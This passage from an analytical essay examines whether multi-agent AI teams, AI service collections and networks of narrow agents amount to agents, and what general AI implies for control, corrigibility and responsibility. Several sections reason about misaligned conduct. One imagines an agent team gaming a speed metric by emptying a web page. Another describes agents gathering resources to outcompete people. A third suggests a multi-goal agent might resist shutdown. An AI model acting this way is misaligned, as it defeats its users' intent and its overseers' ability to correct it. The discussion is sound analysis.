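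Riedl and Rosas also warn that joint patterns in behaviour don't prove that the parts interact in an equally complicated way. In the guessing game, each agent responds to the same feedback, which depends on all of them, rather than to any other agent in particular. Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, he can conclude that the instruction to think about others changed the pattern, but he can't tell from the measure alone how it did so.

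### A tightly connected group without a goal

Even perfect evidence of synergy would not show that a group is an agent. The two staircase switches have no goals, yet they can have a positive score. If nobody touches them and *V* is whether they differ, *V* predicts its own future perfectly and neither switch predicts it at all, so *S* = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Riedl and Rosas caution that when the members' terms are zero like this, a positive score reflects the choice of *V*.

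The parts can also interact strongly without pursuing anything together. On a busy motorway, one driver brakes, the driver behind brakes harder, and a wave of stopped cars moves backwards for miles. The wave lasts longer than any driver spends in it, and one can predict its path without knowing where anyone is going. But if traffic thins, the wave disappears, and nothing in the system acts to restore it.

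*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) finds synergy inside single language models, mostly between components in the middle layers. According to Riedl and Rosas, disabling these synergistic components harms performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. Their importance to the model is no reason to think that they form an agent within it.

A low score doesn't rule out a goal either. Suppose three identical flight computers keep an aircraft on course, and each one's state gives the same bit of information about the aircraft's next position. If the state of the whole also gives only that bit, *S* = 1 − 3 = −2. The system still corrects the aircraft's course when the wind changes.

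To find out whether Riedl's groups pursue the target, one would have to change the game and see whether they adapt. One could move the target halfway through, or force one agent to say 50 every time and see whether the others compensate. The causal test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose relies on such changes. Riedl changed the prompts but not the game. Each agent had the goal in its instructions, but the two friends trying to meet for lunch also shared a goal, and that didn't make them one agent.

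### When teams do better than single agents

A team might also be regarded as a whole because it achieves more than its members could alone. But comparisons are often unfair, because ten agents use more computation than one. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a team's performance by the best that a single agent could achieve with the same resources. Only a ratio above 1 would count as a gain from collaboration.

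On questions that require several linked facts, that ratio is usually 1 or less. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens for reasoning, and the single agents did at least as well. One reason is that an agent summarizing information for another can lose some of it but can't add any. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team gets more computation. *PACE* (2026) breaks down their results. Teams that debated led by 0.077 with only 100 tokens for reasoning, but that limit cut off the reasoning on both sides. From 1,000 tokens upwards, single agents led by 0.023 to 0.035.

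Extra computation doesn't always help. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with three roles used two to three times as much computation as a single agent and only matched its score of 0.739. Teams can also do worse than their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), they fell short of that member by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, even when the agents knew which one was the expert. The agents compromised when they should have deferred to the expert, especially in larger teams, though compromising also made the teams harder to mislead.

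Teams did much better on long tasks where a program could check every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up software or formalising a mathematical proof. They compared each team's result with the best result from agents working separately, because repeated attempts help even without teamwork. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, one run chosen at random scores 5.4 on average, while the better of two runs chosen at random scores 7.1 on average.

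On one machine-learning task, ten agents sharing a message board scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, a ratio of about 1.14 by Fan and colleagues' measure. Eight of the 12 tasks showed the same pattern. The agents mostly posted what they had tried and how well it had worked, and others built on it. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. Copying may explain why the bigger teams did worse, since everyone can settle on one approach too early.

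These teams had no manager and made no joint decisions, and a team's score was the best result that any member submitted. When Wang and colleagues replaced the message board with a lead agent that assigned work and collected reports, the teams did worse on all three tasks they compared, worse even than separate agents. Workers had to wait for the lead and could learn from each other only through it. A team with a lead looks more like a single agent, and its poor results are no reason to deny that it is one, since a badly run company can be an agent too.

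### A lead agent, shared notes and divided work

Suppose a programmer asks a team of agents, instead of a single assistant, to make a slow web page load faster. A lead agent divides the work among three others, and all four can read and write a shared file. The workers in Wang and colleagues' managed teams had no such file. A structure like this can arise without anyone designing it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that about 1,200 agents organised themselves and took on assigned roles in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

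List and Pettit's conditions for agency are fairly easy to apply to the web-page team. Its representational states are partly in the shared file and partly in the text each agent is working from. One worker might write that the page fetches the same picture forty times, and another that each fetch takes 50 milliseconds. These notes imply a delay of two seconds if the fetches happen one after another, but neither worker has calculated this. The team has a belief about the delay only if something in the team combines the notes and acts on the result, which is normally the lead's job.

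The team's main motivational state is the programmer's request, which the lead keeps in its instructions and turns into a list of tasks. Each worker may be given only its own task, such as compressing the pictures. The workers' tools let the team act. If the first repair fails, the lead can assign another, so the team has some of the flexibility that Pettit requires. The team as a whole seems to qualify as an agent. List compares AI systems with group agents because both are goal-directed without being human, and this team would be both an AI system and a group agent.

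However, the team's goal is hardly its own, because the programmer supplies it and the lead agent interprets it for the others. Pettit's worry about a company for which one person always speaks applies here too. A description of the lead could cover everything important about the team's goal.

A good test of whether the goal belongs to the team would be to shut down the lead halfway through and bring in a new one that receives the shared file but not the original request. If the team keeps working towards a faster page, its goal was stored in the file and in the way the team works, and didn't depend on one member. If the team stops or switches to something else, the goal was the old lead's. A team that passed would have a goal that outlasted the first lead, but it would still be pursuing what the programmer and that lead had wanted.

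The team's procedures could produce a goal that differed in content. If the workers report only loading times and the lead always keeps the fastest version, the team might gradually strip the page of its pictures and then its text, even though the programmer, the lead and every worker would reject an empty page if asked. One such result could be an accident of bad rules. But if the programmer protected the pictures and the text, and the team found other ways to empty the page, we would need to attribute a goal to the team itself to predict what it did next. None of these team experiments checked whether a team would do this.

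## A general AI system: would it have to be a complex agent?

A team of agents that repairs web pages may have a goal, but it does only one kind of work. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be much more versatile. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a general-purpose AI system that can do any task humans can routinely do. The blog post *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* claims that an AGI would have to be a complex agent, but gives no argument for this.

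### From many tasks to many goals

The missing argument presumably goes like this:

1. A general AI can do any task that humans can routinely do.
2. These tasks have different goals.
3. So a general AI has many goals.
4. Its time and computing power are limited, so it has to rank its goals, trade them off and switch between them.
5. Anything that does this is a complex agent.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. A taxi driver can drive to any address in the city without wanting to go to all of them. We can write a system's ability as a function π(*s*, *g*), which takes a situation *s* and a goal *g* and returns an action. A general system returns good actions for a very wide range of goals, but it has a goal only once something fixes *g*. A user's request might fix it for an hour, or a designer might fix it permanently.

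A system could even be as general as possible and have only one goal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, base their idea of general intelligence on a score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum covers every task *μ* that a computer could in principle simulate. *V* is system *π*'s expected reward in the task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Suppose there were only three tasks, which take 1, 2 and 3 bits to describe. A specialist that earns 1 in the first task and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A system that earns 0.7 in all three scores 0.7 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛), or about 0.61.

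A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, although no real computer could run it exactly. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, and each task determines what earns reward. In the blogger's classification, it would be a simple agent.

The fourth step has problems too. A system that handles one request at a time can work through a queue, as a printer does, without weighing the requests against each other. A single request can contain conflicting aims. For example, someone who asks for help moving house wants the move to be cheap, quick and gentle on the furniture. But if the system scores each plan by a fixed formula, such as the price plus 100 euros for each day of delay, we could equally say that it has one goal, which is to get the best score. Counting goals is even harder because the blogger's word "subgoals" could also cover the steps of a plan.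 Even the table-top robot takes several steps to right a bottle, and nobody would call it complex for that reason.

A weaker and more plausible claim is that an AI acting for people over long periods would probably need several lasting goals or constraints, because no request lists everything the system should leave alone. This need comes from how people would use the system, so a narrow AI that ran a power station for years would also need such goals or constraints.

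### Services in place of an agent

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general ability may not need to belong to an agent. It could instead belong to a growing collection of AI services. According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service produces a limited result with limited resources in a limited time, whereas an AGI agent would pursue open-ended goals indefinitely. In Drexler's main example, a translation service takes in one text, puts out another and is then finished. Extensive knowledge of law, chemistry and psychology might improve its translations, but he sees no reason why this knowledge would make it pursue anything beyond the translation.

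The collection becomes general because one of its services is developing new services. Suppose a town wants to predict which of its water pipes will burst, and no existing service can do this. One service works out what the town needs and asks about anything unclear. Others propose designs, then build and test a predictor, and another monitors how well it works in use. If the collection can extend itself in this way to any task people want done, it is as general as an AGI.

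Drexler thinks a general AI system could also improve itself. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of such tasks. Existing systems would then build better ones, without any single system having to rewrite itself.

He denies that such a collection must act like one agent. Suppose both sides in a lawsuit use the same translation service. It translates as well as it can for each side, although they want opposite outcomes, and nothing in the collection specifies who should win. So the collection has no motivational state about the lawsuit, even if every service in it is a simple agent.

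*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then use for many tasks. The critic had pictured Drexler's services as separate models, each trained from scratch for its own task, but allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. The critic is right that a service doesn't need a narrow model, since most AI services now run on general ones. But a general model can still translate a contract for one user, plan a route for another and stop after each task, so the objection counts against narrow models more than against limited tasks.

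Nothing obvious would prevent someone from using the services to build an agent. A person who wants to get rich might order a system that earns as much money as possible, in any way it can find, without supervision. Drexler accepts that advanced services would make AGI agents easier to build. In a later essay, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he writes that his model adds to worries about agents without replacing them, and that dangerous agents could emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably. His argument is therefore that general ability can exist without a general agent, which is enough to refute the claim that a general AI system would have to be an agent.

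### An agent in separate pieces

A general AI could also have everything an agent needs, but in separate systems. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this decomposed agency and list four ingredients: goals, knowledge of the situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to carry plans out. People already divide these among themselves in several ways.

| Arrangement | What one party provides | What the other provides | Everyday example |
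|---|---|---|---|
| Planning adviser | Goals, knowledge and action | Plans | A coach |
| Planning oracle | Goals and action | Knowledge and plans | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment to take at home |
| Agentic tool | Goals, the overall plan and most of the knowledge | Action, with some knowledge and planning of its own | A web designer working to a brief |
| Autonomous agent | Goals | Everything else | An executor carrying out a will |

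An AI system could be divided further. One model might keep track of the situation and another make plans, while ordinary software carries them out and a text file holds the goals. The planner is the function π(*s*, *g*), and the file supplies *g*.

This works only if the planner has no goals of its own. People can plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner choosing locks, for example, can work out how she would break into her own house. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take this as a sign that planning without ulterior motives is possible in principle. But they warn that developers may find it hard to train a very strong planner without accidentally giving it goals that could distort its plans, and they leave the question open.

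An agent divided into parts can still be an agent. Once somebody connects the parts and leaves them running, the whole system meets List's conditions for agency. If the file that holds its goals contains only one, the system is a simple agent. If someone adds four more goals and a rule for choosing between them, it becomes a complex agent, although its abilities haven't changed.

### General ability from many narrower agents

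Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents none of which is general. Their main reason is economic. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough for a particular job. Shared communication standards let these agents find each other and pass on work. In their example, four agents produce a financial analysis that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent has the second search for news and company filings, the third extract the revenue and income figures, and the fourth run code to find trends. The first then writes the summary.

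Specialists don't always do better, though. Suppose a job has four steps, and a generalist gets each step right 85 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the whole job is 0.85⁴, or about 0.52. Four specialists who are each right 95 per cent of the time would have a chance of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, if they lost nothing in passing on the work. If each of the three handovers succeeds 90 per cent of the time, their chance falls to about 0.59, still better than the generalist's. If each handover succeeds only 85 per cent of the time, it falls to 0.50. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a collective is efficient only if the gains from specialisation, variety, parallel work and checking outweigh the burden of sharing context.

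Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such systems are a foreseeable route to AGI. They note that nobody had proved the systems better than single models overall, and offer derivations in the systems' favour, starting with the simple case of a router that sends each task to a suitable model. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends a bolder claim, that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would already be a general intelligence. It argues that human experts also rely on a huge store of patterns from their own fields, as the chess champion Garry Kasparov did, and we don't deny that they are intelligent. That may be a good account of expertise, but an ordinary person can also learn a job that nobody in the family has done, and an archipelago could match this only if it had some way of creating a new expert.

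Tomašev and colleagues also argued from the limits of single agents, writing in December 2025 that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. Genewein and colleagues mention a later project in which AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which would presumably take a person far more than three hours. A single success doesn't establish a time horizon, and several agents may have shared the work. But if single agents can now manage much longer tasks than in 2025, there is less reason to think that long tasks require a network. The argument that specialised agents may be cheaper would still stand.

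### A firm or a market

A patchwork could be a group agent or a market. Tomašev and colleagues think agents could form both. Agents in a fully automated firm would work to a common plan, and the firm might have beliefs and goals that its members don't share. Agents in a market would each pursue their own ends, and prices would coordinate them.

Suppose that demand for legal translation doubles. An automated firm would notice the shortage and decide whether moving agents to legal work fits its plans. In a market, the price of legal translation would rise, and agents who could do the work would switch to it because it paid better. The shortage might end equally fast either way. One could even call the price a representational state, since it tracks scarcity, but no state of the market specifies that shortages should end, so the market isn't an agent on List's conditions. A market of narrow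 agents could therefore have general ability without being a complex agent, or any kind of agent. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in this form as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

Many arrangements fall between these two. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) describes small committees with no chair, teams in which a lead agent assigns work and combines the results, and separate groups that don't always communicate directly. A closely managed network is more like one agent, but it may be worse at research, because a cautious manager might suppress a wild hypothesis that a separate group would have explored.

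A developer can test a single model for general ability before releasing it, but nobody may be in a position to test a whole network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs that a patchwork AGI has arrived:

- Networks routinely solve tasks that none of their agents can solve alone, in enough different areas to count as general.
- The best teams can handle increasingly complex tasks.
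- New collaborations keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Stable groups form within the network and exchange large amounts of information, acting as lasting "intelligence cores".

The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better way of assigning tasks. The network might also hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it alone set the objectives and coordinated the work.

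A market could show the first three signs, which concern only ability. The fourth comes closer to measuring integration, but a group of traders can also be stable and exchange a lot of information. An observer could therefore see all four signs and still not know whether the network had a goal.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that after AGI, automated firms whose members are themselves general AI systems could be group agents and could become superintelligent, which means outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They give the example of a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The firm's members could be copies of one model, and a chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. Genewein and colleagues don't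 know whether near-identical members would gain much by working together, since human groups benefit from having members who know different things.

An automated firm might be a simpler agent than one staffed by people. Cyert and March's firms had several goals, partly because different staff pushed for different things. If copies of one model replaced the staff, all with instructions to maximise profit, the firm might be a composite agent with general ability and only that goal. List observes that a profit-maximising firm may already fit the economists' picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does, and a firm without people might fit it better still.

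### Would agents outcompete tools?

Some AI safety researchers reply that services and separate planners won't last, because systems with goals will outcompete them. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more money, knowledge and influence. Unlike a tool, which gathers these only when somebody uses it, an agent can gather them, use them to gather more, and turn to its final goal later.

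Small advantages would add up. Suppose two companies start out the same size. If one is run by people with AI tools and grows by 20 per cent a year, and the other is run by an AI agent and grows by 25 per cent, the second will be more than twice as large after 20 years. People couldn't keep up by getting better tools, because the agent could use those tools too. One defender of this view compares the human decision-maker to a passenger in a car, whose muscles do nothing to make it go faster.

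Drexler answers that speed matters most in tactical decisions and quality matters most in strategic ones. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also propose excellent options, so people lose little by keeping the final choice. This seems right for a factory that takes three years to build, where a week spent comparing proposals adds less than 1 per cent to the time. The argument doesn't help much in trading or cyber-defence, where a delay of a few seconds may be too long. Human approval also takes more time as the number of decisions grows, and a company that makes thousands of strategic choices a day could not have people examine each one properly.

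Competition is therefore a good reason to expect some open-ended agents, but a much weaker reason to expect complex ones. If the agents that gather the most resources win, an agent that cares only about resources could do very well.

### Are current systems general?

The newest models can do things that few people can. The latest version of *From AGI to ASI* lists OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. It also mentions that AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them.

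Researchers disagree about how close AI is to AGI. *Emergence is Overrated* suggests that AGI may already be emerging as systems gain one specialised ability after another. Liao and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that true AGI had not appeared, even though models scored very high on tests. They also wrote that no single model did best on every test.

The answer may depend on which system is supposed to be general. If different models are best at different tasks, a system that sends each task to the best model for it could be general even if no single model is.

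The answer also depends on how general AI is defined. Genewein and colleagues set a fairly low bar, roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. They still describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and report fairly broad agreement that current methods won't be sufficient. The abilities they list as missing include learning continually from experience and making reliable decisions in changing environments. Tomašev and colleagues' definition would also count physical tasks, such as clearing a blocked drain, which Genewein and colleagues' definition leaves out.

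A system can prove a theorem or find a security flaw without choosing its own goals, because people can choose the problem. A model may therefore have fairly general abilities and still depend on people to give it a goal, although its training may have left it with constraints that conflict with their request.

### Burning down the house

It might be good news if general AI turned out to be a complex agent. *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* observes that complex agents generally avoid sweeping actions that serve one goal and trample many others. That is why people without an oven don't burn down their house to bake a cake. The post treats this restraint as a large part of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

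Having several goals doesn't guarantee that an agent will show restraint, because much depends on how it combines them. Suppose an action would advance one goal by 10 and set each of eight others back by 1. An agent that adds up the effects with equal weights will go ahead, because the total is +2. An agent that rejects any action that sets back even one goal, like Wentworth's pizza committee, will refuse. An agent that only needs every goal to stay above an acceptable level, like Cyert and March's firms, will go ahead if the eight goals can each drop by 1 and still be above that level. People also sometimes choose sweeping actions, as when a retreating army blows up its own country's bridges or a family demolishes a house to build a better one.

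The restraint also protects only what the agent cares about. Someone with twenty goals, none involving the neighbours, has no reason of this kind to spare the neighbours' house. An AI could care about its budget, its deadline and the quality of its work and still flood a valley that doesn't matter to any of them. And an agent can't avoid damage it doesn't foresee.

A simple agent may show the same restraint. If its only goal is to have cake every week, it will keep the house because it needs the kitchen. It would burn the house down only if it no longer needed the kitchen. The number of goals an agent has therefore matters less than whether those goals include what other people value and whether the agent keeps needing the things it might destroy.

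The link to corrigibility is even weaker. For an agent with twenty goals, being switched off would be a sweeping change, because it would end progress on all of them. The reasoning that stops such an agent from burning down the house could also lead it to resist being switched off. It would need a separate goal of accepting correction that outweighed the rest.

### Could an AI be responsible, or have rights?

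List thinks that if a general AI were an agent and did serious harm, holding the AI itself responsible could be justified under the same three conditions as for a company. The AI would need moral agency, access to the information it needs, and control over its choices. It would then be responsible in its own right, much as an adult is responsible for what she does although her parents made her who she is. Operators, owners and designers would still be responsible for their own parts in the harm.

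List describes two ways to build an AI that can make moral judgments. Engineers could write moral rules into it, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality. They could instead train it on many examples of good decisions, which may reproduce human judgment better but is harder to verify. He proposes that regulators let autonomous AI make high-stakes decisions only if the AI, or a legal representative who takes over its responsibility, is fit to be held responsible. The AI might also need assets or insurance to pay for any damage.

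List discusses the objection that a company can respond to moral reasons only because the people in it can. An AI has no such members. He replies that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the whole responds to reasons. This seems right, but responding to reasons takes more than talking about them. Language models can now discuss ethics fluently, but Zhou and Ackerman found that the preferences models state have little effect on how well the models work. To be a moral agent in List's sense, an AI would have to change what it does when it has a good moral reason to, even when this makes its task harder.

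In 2017 a report for the European Parliament recommended considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be liable for damage. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List answers that making an AI a legal person needn't excuse the people behind it, any more than making a company a legal person excuses its directors. Sharkey's worry is still reasonable, because people already use shell companies to hide who is responsible, and they could use an AI with legal personhood and no money in the same way. The requirement for assets or insurance is therefore essential to List's proposal.

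The rights List has in mind are limited and derivative, like a company's. An AI might have the right to make contracts, for example, if this served people's interests. To have rights for its own sake, he thinks, it would at least need the potential for conscious experience. In 2021 he saw no sign of this in existing AI, because he thought consciousness requires a kind of highly integrated processing found in mammals' brains but not in conventional computers. He draws partly on integrated information theory, one of several competing theories. He doesn't rule out that future computers built more like brains could qualify.

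If general ability arrived as a market of agents, this approach would address only part of the problem. A regulator could require every agent in the market to be fit to bear responsibility, and each might then do its own job acceptably while their combined work caused a disaster. Tomašev and colleagues point out that responsibility is hard to trace through a large network in which many agents each contribute a little to the harm. The regulator could hold an automated firm responsible, but a market makes no judgments or choices of its own, so it can't meet List's conditions. The regulator would have to change the rules under which the agents trade.
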